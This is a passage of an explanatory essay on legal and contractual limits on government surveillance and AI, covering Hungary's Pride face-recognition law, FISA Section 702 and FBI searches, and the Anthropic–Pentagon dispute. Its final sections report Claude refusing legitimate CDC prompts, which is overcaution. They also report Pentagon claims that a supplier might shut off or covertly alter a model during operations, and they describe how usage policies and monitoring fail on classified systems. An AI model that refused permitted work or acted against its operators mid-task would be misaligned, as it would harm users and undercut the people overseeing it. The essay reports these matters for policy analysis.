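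The Act's definition partly supports EDRi, because it counts identification after a short delay as live so that nobody can evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. EDRi would have a strong case if the police received names while people were still marching, but the ban on live recognition would not apply if they sent off photographs a week later.

If the recognition was live, none of the three exceptions would apply, because the marchers were not missing, did not threaten anyone's life and faced a fine instead of four years in prison. The government would also have had difficulty claiming the national-security exemption because, as EDRi notes in its legal analysis, Hungarian law itself classifies the processing of data about petty offences as law enforcement. The ban on inferring sexual orientation probably would not help the marchers, though, because the software would only match a face to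 a name. Their presence at Pride might suggest their orientation, but the software would not infer it from their faces.

A Hungarian court or data-protection authority could have stopped the scanning if it was willing to confront the government. Orbán's government had ended the previous data-protection commissioner's term early, in 2011. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, but he did not get his job back. The European Commission could also have taken Hungary to that court, which is independent of Hungarian ministers but slow. The court ruled against the 2021 law in April 2026, almost five years after parliament passed it.

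Budapest Pride took place on 28 June 2025 despite the ban. Article 5 was already in force, but nobody could yet impose a fine for breaking it. The mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared the march a city event, and The Journal's *Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years* reports that it drew its largest crowd ever. The police later said they would not take action against participants, but Infobae's *Un año después de la prohibición de Orbán* (2026) reports that prosecutors opened proceedings against the mayor and other organisers, and that Géza Buzás-Hábel, who organised a march in Pécs, received a fine.

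Voters removed Orbán's government in April 2026. Police allowed the Budapest Pride march in June, and on 13 October the new parliament voted 139 to 51 to delete the anti-LGBTQ provisions of the 2021 law. The face-recognition power was still in force in May, according to Infobae, and there is no sign that the October vote repealed it. *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (Metro Weekly, 2026) reports that Human Rights Watch warned the month before the vote that the bill left in place other provisions the authorities had used to ban Pride.

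The size of the crowd, an election and a ruling on a different law did more to protect the marchers than the AI Act, which played no visible part. The power to scan petty offenders remains in Hungarian law, so a future government could ban an assembly on some other ground and use it against people who attend.

### Protection outside the AI Act

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires governments to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions and to provide remedies for human rights violations, but it does not list banned practices as Article 5 of the EU AI Act does. It applies to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each government can choose how to deal with other companies.

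The convention's security exemption is also broad. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Unlike the AI Act, it states that these activities must still comply with international human-rights law, including when secret services carry them out. They must also respect democratic institutions, but the convention creates no court to which a citizen could complain.

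The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, to take effect. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* lists the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada among the signatories, but signing alone does not bind a country to the convention's terms. Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports that the European Parliament backed EU accession by 455 votes to 101 and that EU governments had yet to give final approval. North Macedonia has also signed but must complete a legal review before ratifying, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

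The older European Convention on Human Rights does have a court, which has already ruled on a case like Hungary's. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, apparently identified him with face recognition, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to give notice of his one-man protest.

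In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. It held that live face recognition requires an especially strong justification, and that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester could not be justified. Its reasoning also covered identifying him from photographs, so it applies to recognition after the event, which Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not ban. Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The Court accepted his account partly for that reason, which makes it harder for a government to win by keeping no records.

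The Court awarded him €9,800 in damages plus costs. But Russia had left the convention in September 2022 and had passed a law against carrying out new judgments. Hungary is still bound by the convention, so a Hungarian marcher could rely on the ruling.

China regulates the same technology very differently. Under rules that took effect in June 2025, companies must have a specific and necessary purpose for using face recognition and must generally offer people another way to identify themselves. They may not install it in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets, but the rules allow it in other public places where it is necessary for public security. The rules therefore give people some protection against companies but very little against the police. Any organisation that stores the faces of at least 100,000 people must also register with the authorities, so the state knows which companies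 hold large collections of faces.

### Fines and orders against companies

Clearview AI, a company in New York, has collected more than 60 billion images from websites and sells face searches mainly to law enforcement. A police officer uploads a photograph and receives matching pictures with links to where they appeared. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands found that Clearview had broken EU data-protection law and fined it a total of nearly €100 million. The Austrian privacy group noyb says Clearview has not paid the fines, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. The company has no office in the EU, so regulators there have little to seize. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, hoping to make Clearview's executives personally liable.

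Britain has not collected its £7.5 million fine either. Clearview argues that British data-protection law doesn't cover it because it serves only foreign law enforcement. A tribunal rejected that argument in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal scheduled a three-day hearing for October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview also told the court that an order to delete its British data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The company may be exaggerating, but if it is right, a deletion order threatens it far more than a fine it can leave unpaid.

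Article 5 of the AI Act might not have stopped Clearview. The Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results that someone uses there. If Clearview sold searches only to American police, it could argue that the ban on scraping did not apply, even though many of the faces in its database are European. American law has had more effect because American courts have jurisdiction over the company. In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit under an Illinois biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States.

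Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, was also easy for regulators to act against. From 2012 to 2020, it used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it had previously suspected of theft. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, said the system produced thousands of false matches, partly because Rite Aid had used poor photographs and had not tested the system's accuracy. Staff followed customers, accused them in front of their families or searched them, and one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

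In December 2023, the FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, but did not fine it. Rite Aid had stopped using its face recognition system more than three years earlier. The company was already bankrupt at the time of the order and closed its last shops in October 2025, so the order could affect its behavior for less than two years.

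Australia's privacy commissioner issued a milder order in a newer case. In September 2025, she found that the retailer Kmart had tried to catch refund fraud by unlawfully scanning the faces of everyone who entered 28 of its shops between 2020 and 2022. She ordered Kmart not to repeat the practice and to publish a statement, but did not fine it.

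## Binding a government's own security agencies

The FTC could order Rite Aid to switch off its cameras, but it has no such power over the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) or the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Other laws limit what information American security agencies may collect and read, and how they may use weapons. Some of these limits are in the Constitution and statutes, and the rest are in orders and policies that the president or his appointees wrote and can rewrite. The American case deserves a close look because these agencies have access to the leading AI systems and the government publishes yearly figures on some of its surveillance.

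### Warrants and bought data

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause. For decades, the Supreme Court held that people lost this protection for records they had shared with a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception for cell phone location records. Investigators had obtained 127 days of these records for a robbery suspect's phone, almost 13,000 location points, using a court order that required less than probable cause. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining even seven days of such records was a search and generally needed a warrant.

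The majority called its decision narrow. It did not rule on ordinary security cameras or on collection for national security. The case concerned records that the government forced a company to hand over, and some agencies believe the ruling does not cover records they buy. Data brokers collect and resell personal information, including locations from phone apps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for such purchases. On that view, an agency that needs a warrant to get a protester's movements from a phone company can buy similar data from a broker without one.

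In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to ban police and intelligence agencies from buying such data, but the Senate never voted on the bill. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), more than 25 civil-society groups asked Congress again in November 2026 to close this "data broker loophole".

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. It works in four steps:

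1. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to approve the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules for targeting, storing and searching.
2. If the court approves, the agencies choose their own targets, who must be foreigners believed to be abroad. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023.
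3. Companies hand over the targets' messages, including those to and from Americans.
4. Analysts search the stored messages. They can search for an American's name or email address without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

The last step, searching messages the government has already collected, is the most disputed. CSIS's *Section 702*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, compares it to an FBI agent looking at tax returns that the government already holds, and notes that the surveillance court has held four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. A federal trial judge disagreed in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, who was in prison for trying to support terrorists. She ruled that collecting his messages lawfully did not automatically entitle the FBI to search them without a warrant. TheBlaze reports that she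 let the evidence stand on other grounds, so he stayed in prison. A 2024 proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026).

Congress tightened the rules for FBI searches that year in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, but the law also expanded the programme. It allowed collection on international drug trafficking and widened the definition of companies that the government can compel to help. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, told Congress that the range of companies covered was "dizzying". The government says it has used the wider definition sparingly.

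Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress had extended it twice, first for 10 days and then for 45. Collection continued because court approvals already in force remain valid until they expire and companies must still comply, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court had renewed its approval in March, so by the Brennan Center's calculation the agencies can collect until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The expiry date therefore gave critics some leverage, but the agencies could still collect for nine months after the law lapsed.

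Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, also wants a vote this year because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

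### Orders and policies that a president can change

Section 702 covers collection from companies in the United States. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most of what US agencies collect abroad. The agencies must follow privacy procedures that the attorney general approves, but no court reviews the programmes each year. Americans' messages can end up in this collection, since an email between two people in Chicago may pass through a cable or server in another country.

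A president can amend an executive order at any time and may not have to tell anyone. In 2007, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president can depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. The published order may therefore not describe what security agencies do.

Some senators have also considered an executive order as a substitute for Section 702. Six days before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, to have one drafted "if necessary". FISA is, by its own terms, the exclusive basis for electronic surveillance inside the United States, so a company could challenge such an order, but only if its managers were willing to fight the government over a secret demand.

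In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, keep a human in charge and let people appeal. These rules would apply to an ordinary federal police force that uses face recognition to find robbers. But they exclude national-security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and makes senior officials review many autonomous weapons before anyone builds or fields them. It does not ban weapons that select their own targets. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI and to update the directive within 90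 days. The directive can stop a colonel from fielding an unreviewed weapon, but not a president who wants it fielded.

### What changes when reading is cheap

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for a month took so many officers that police rarely did it. Staffing similarly limited how many intercepted messages agencies could read.

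The surveillance court said in 2011 that the NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. At one message a minute, eight hours a day, 230 days a year, reading them all would take more than 2,200 analysts.

250 million ÷ (60 × 8 × 230) ≈ 2,300 analysts

Now suppose that each message contains 1,000 tokens and that an agency uses the 10-billion-weight model from the earlier surveillance example.

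250 million × 1,000 × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10²¹ FLOP

One chip could do that in about 143 days, and renting it would cost about $19,000. The collection has probably grown since 2011, and a small model would misread many messages, but cost is no longer a reason to leave most of them unread.

The search rules are designed for an analyst who first decides whom to look for. FISA defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" Americans' communications. A model could read every message and list those that mention a planned demonstration without being given anyone's name. Government lawyers could argue that this is not a query and that the rules on approval, written justification and audits therefore do not apply. The surveillance court might reject that argument, but only if it learned of the practice.

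The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reasonably concluded in 2014 that the Section 702 programme would be a poor tool for repressing dissent, because agencies may not knowingly collect messages exchanged solely among people in the United States. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the board's staff, repeats this conclusion. The same reasoning does not apply to data bought from brokers, which can cover Americans who have never written to a foreigner. An agency could give a model years of bought location records and ask it to identify people who regularly attend opposition meetings.

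### The 2026 bills and the defence bill

Democratic senators introduced three bills in 2026 to write limits on military AI into law. They introduced the first soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons began. The trade publication MeriTalk lists the bills' main provisions.

| Bill | Sponsor | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (March) | Elissa Slotkin | Bans AI from authorising a nuclear launch, and autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation |
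| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (June) | Kirsten Gillibrand | Restricts AI in nuclear weapons, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons; requires senior approval for "high-consequence actions" |
| HALO Act (June) | Adam Schiff | Keeps a human commander in charge of any use of force; bans profiling people solely for constitutionally protected activity, and acquiring personal data in violation of federal privacy protections |

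All three apply to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would not directly restrict the FBI or the immigration police, which belong to other departments. The HALO Act would partly close this gap, because its bans would also apply when the military gives other agencies intelligence or logistical help. It would also let personnel report misuse of AI anonymously. But its ban on profiling people "solely" for protected activity has the same loophole as the EU ban on predicting crime, because an agency could avoid the ban by adding an old trespassing charge to the profile.

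In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence bill with its own AI provisions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text:

- requires human judgment over the use of force, and systems that operators can supervise and stop;
- requires records of how a system selects targets;
- creates a register of failures and near misses;
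- forbids AI to decide on launching or detonating a nuclear weapon.

The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, and its text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other senators' bills. The committee largely followed a proposal by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

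Senator Mark Kelly's amendment would write Directive 3000.09 into law, so a president could no longer weaken it by memorandum. But the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, and the committee's list of technical requirements only partly defines it.

It is too early to say which provisions will survive, because Congress had not released the final text by 4 December 2026. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged negotiators to include strong limits.

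### FBI searches for Americans

The best numerical evidence on whether such laws change an agency's behaviour comes from the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data. The figures from 2023 onwards are from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the two highest are from *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article.

| Year to November | Searches for Americans | What the FBI counted |
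|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Every search, including repeats |
| 2022 | About 204,000 | Every search, including repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Each search term once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Each search term once |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Each search term once |

The new counting method lowered the 2022 figure by about 40%. Under the old method, the number of searches still fell by about 94% between 2021 and 2022. The 2021 figure was unusually high because more than half of the searches came from large batches about foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure.

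The figures don't show how many people the FBI looked up. An email address that agents search for 50 times counts once, but a person with ten phone numbers and addresses can count ten times. If an agent runs 50 terms together and one belongs to an American, all 50 count. The FBI can search only the data it receives, which covered about 3% of targets in 2025.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) traces the FBI's problem with improper searches to about 2016, when Justice Department lawyers found a growing number of them. In 2018, the surveillance court held that the FBI's practice violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment. In 2019, the FBI made agents record their reasons for searches, but serious violations continued. According to an encyclopedia article, FBI staff made more than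 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, including searches for Black Lives Matter protesters, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, political donors and members of Congress.

In 2021 and 2022, the FBI began to require advance approval for sensitive searches and changed its software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search. The software change probably accounts for much of the early fall in searches of that data, since some agents had been searching it without meaning to.

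The 2024 law then required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. It also banned most searches that look only for evidence of a crime. The number of searches fell by 90% that year. The inspector general found that widespread improper searching appeared to have stopped and that most remaining violations were slips such as typing errors. The oversight board's staff reported that 98.5% of searches from April to November 2024 followed the rules.

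Fewer searches do not necessarily mean better judgment. Officials told the board's staff that agents also avoided searches because of paperwork, tiredness with audits and fear for their careers. Searches for politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. A government looking for opponents would make such searches, but so might agents investigating foreign hackers who target a politician, so the increase does not prove abuse. The inspector general had only one year of data from after the new law and would not conclude that the improvement would last.

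The official count also leaves out some searches. The surveillance court found in March 2025 that the FBI had used a filtering tool whose searches it had not counted. The tool let an analyst reading a target's messages pick out the people who had written to the target, including Americans. The FBI stopped using it. A year later, the court reportedly objected to a similar tool at the FBI and to others at the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency. The Brennan Center concludes that the 2025 figures are incomplete for all three agencies, and Demand Progress, another advocacy group, says the government kept no audit trail. Both groups relied on press accounts of a classified ruling. If those accounts are right, the rules improved the searches that agents recorded, but nobody knows the total number of searches.

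### Face recognition after local bans

Local bans are a different test because city councils wrote the rules that bound the police. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020. In 2022, the council allowed officers to use it to investigate violent crimes, but only by sending an image to trained examiners, and it required regular reports.

In May 2025, The Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had been getting live alerts since early 2023 from Project NOLA, a private charity with more than 200 facial recognition cameras. When a camera detected someone on a watch list, an app notified officers. The alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests, and the department included none of those arrests in its reports to the city council. The police chief had suspended the alerts in April, while the newspaper was investigating.

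The Post had found a simpler evasion a year earlier. Austin had banned the technology, but officers there received the results of at least 13 face searches from a neighbouring town's police. San Francisco officers asked other agencies for at least five searches.

These cases show that a ban that covers only one police force can fail if another organisation does the search, but they don't show that bans have no effect. Thirteen known searches in about four years is very few for a city the size of Austin, which might have run thousands without a ban. But reporters could count only searches that left a record, and the New Orleans figure comes partly from the charity itself. Nobody has compared many cities with and without bans while checking what their police did.

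### Which constitutional rights governments respect

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compared constitutional protections for six political rights in 186 countries with existing scores of how well each government respected those rights. Countries whose constitutions protected the right to form unions or political parties tended to respect those rights more. Chilton and Versteeg found no such effect for rights that people exercise individually, such as free speech and freedom of movement.

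They explain the difference by who defends the right. A union has members, money, lawyers and a strong reason to resist a government that tries to close it. A person the government silences usually has to fight alone. Their 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, extends the argument to religious groups.

Countries choose their own constitutions, so a country with strong unions may write union rights into its constitution and respect them for reasons other than the constitution. Chilton and Versteeg use statistical methods to reduce this problem but cannot run an experiment. The scores also depend on experts' judgments, and privacy was not among the six rights studied.

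If their explanation is right, surveillance law is in a weak position. Privacy is an individual right, and someone under secret surveillance doesn't know that their privacy needs defending. Groups such as the Brennan Center can campaign on everyone's behalf, but they usually cannot show which of their members the government has watched. A ban would probably work better if the law also gave some organisation the right to inspect the agency's records and the means to sue.

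### How violations come to light

The inspector general credits oversight with exposing the FBI's improper searches. Justice Department lawyers reviewed samples and reported violations to the surveillance court, which ordered changes and later allowed the release of edited opinions. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes an earlier inspector general's report, which found that poor communication between the FBI and those lawyers had substantially delayed the reporting of violations to the court.

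The court is more independent, since its judges have life tenure and a president can't dismiss them. In February 2025 it rejected the first application to use Section 702 against drug traffickers, then approved it in April after the government strengthened the protections for Americans. But the government presents most of the facts, and the court may not learn about a tool if officials have decided that using it doesn't count as a search.

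The bodies that supply the court and Congress with facts have become weaker. The FBI's internal audit office, which Attorney General William Barr created in 2020, has long had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025, the FBI told staff it would merge the office into another division and abolish its director's post. The director resigned the next month. The Pentagon office that would test autonomous weapons under the Senate's defence bill faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

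The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members to make decisions. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed its three Democrats, leaving one member. That May, a district judge ruled two of the dismissals unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. The staff's 2026 report on Section 702 therefore came out without a vote by the board. Its favourable findings may still be correct, since they agree with the inspector general's, but no Democrat remained to dissent, as members had done in the past.

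Journalists and lawsuits have supplied some of the missing information. The public learned of the court's March 2026 objections from The New York Times (The American Prospect, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, sued for records of FBI violations. The FBI offered a first monthly release of 128 pages in August, two months after Congress was due to decide on renewal. In April, the top Republican and top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee asked the government to publish the court's ruling within 15 days, but it was still secret on 4 December.

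## Writing limits into government contracts

A president can rewrite an executive order alone but normally needs a company's agreement to loosen the limits in its contract. American agencies buy their most capable AI models from private companies, so a supplier can try to forbid uses that the law allows. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, and the dispute led to two federal rulings in 2026 on what the government may do to a supplier that refuses the government's terms.

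### What a supplier can control and check

| Limit | How it works | What the supplier can check on a classified system |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer promises not to use the model in a certain way | Nothing directly, unless the contract gives its staff access |
| Usage policy | The contract makes the supplier's list of forbidden uses binding | Nothing directly, unless the contract gives its staff access |
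| Model behaviour | Training makes the model refuse some requests | How the model behaves before delivery, but not what users later ask it |
| Hosting | The supplier runs the model, so it can review requests and suspend the customer | Nothing, if someone else runs the model |

Anthropic could see almost nothing of how national-security agencies used Claude Gov, the version of Claude it made for them. Judge Rita Lin, who decided one of the company's two lawsuits, set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems,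 the company can't access it, change it or shut it down. Lin therefore called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

A model's training still affects its answers on a classified network. But a model that summarises one intercepted message cannot distinguish an investigation of one person from an operation that reads the mail of 300 million. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

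A supplier that can't see the government's prompts has to learn of a breach from someone who can, such as a whistle-blower or another contractor. If the supplier sued, the government could classify the evidence. The supplier could also withhold its next model, but the old one would keep running. Anthropic, for example, cannot update Claude Gov in place and has to deliver a complete replacement.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

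American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it received a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

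In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

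On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the customer do anything the law currently allows, and the government's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret that law. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency could use a model to analyse the location data that the agency believes it may buy without a warrant.

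The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get one. He called this an "approval role" in operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, a commander could reasonably object to having to call a company for permission during an attack, even if the company would probably agree.

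### The threat to compel Anthropic

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

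The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was based on the act's information-gathering powers.

It would have been simpler to force Anthropic to supply the existing Claude Gov without the two prohibitions, because the Pentagon already had the model and the prohibitions were only written terms. Ordering the company to train a new model that refuses less would have raised harder questions. The act was designed for goods such as steel and ammunition, and it is unclear whether the government can use it to make a company redesign a product as well as supply it. Anthropic could also have argued that the government was violating the First Amendment by compelling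 its engineers to write something they objected to. No court has answered these questions for AI, because Hegseth did not carry out this threat.

If a president can use the act this way, he can override a contractual limit whenever he chooses. The supplier could challenge the order in court, but its executives would risk prosecution if they refused to comply in the meantime.

### The designations of March 2026

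Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

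The formal designations followed on 3 March under two different statutes. Lin found that the Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before, one business day after Hegseth's post. In it, Michael called Anthropic a hostile party that might disable or alter its model during a military operation. On 4 March, he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

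Anthropic estimated that the full set of threatened measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the contract's $200 million maximum value. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. A supplier deciding whether to insist on a limit therefore has to consider both the contract it might lose and its sales to everyone else who works with the government.

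Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March while the case continued. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under the other statute, refused similar relief on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict.

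### Two courts, two statutes

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September.

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the Pentagon use? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national-security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Whose conduct does it cover? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
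| Does it require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did skipping advance notice matter? | Yes, because Anthropic could have corrected a basic mistake | No, because the decision would have been the same |
| What was the outcome? | She set the designation aside | The court upheld the exclusion |

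Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech and the Fifth Amendment by denying Anthropic notice and a hearing. She also found several breaches of administrative law. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. The notices to Congress left out the discussion of less intrusive measures that the statute requires. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

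The Pentagon's account of the danger also changed during the case. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic might well shut Claude off before or during an operation. By the summer, the government had dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. But she rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products.

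Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" its design. The majority accepted that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Henderson thought the 2018 law, like the older one, required malicious intent.

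The different statutes explain much of the disagreement. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252. But the courts also drew different conclusions from the same events. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, says the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin, who had looked at similar evidence, noted that the CDC had used the commercial version and had not complained about how Anthropic fixed the problem. On the operation, the record before her showed only that an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in a comment to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object.

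Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, so asking another contractor was one of the few ways to check whether the Pentagon was following the contract. Michael then cited the questioning as evidence of hostility.

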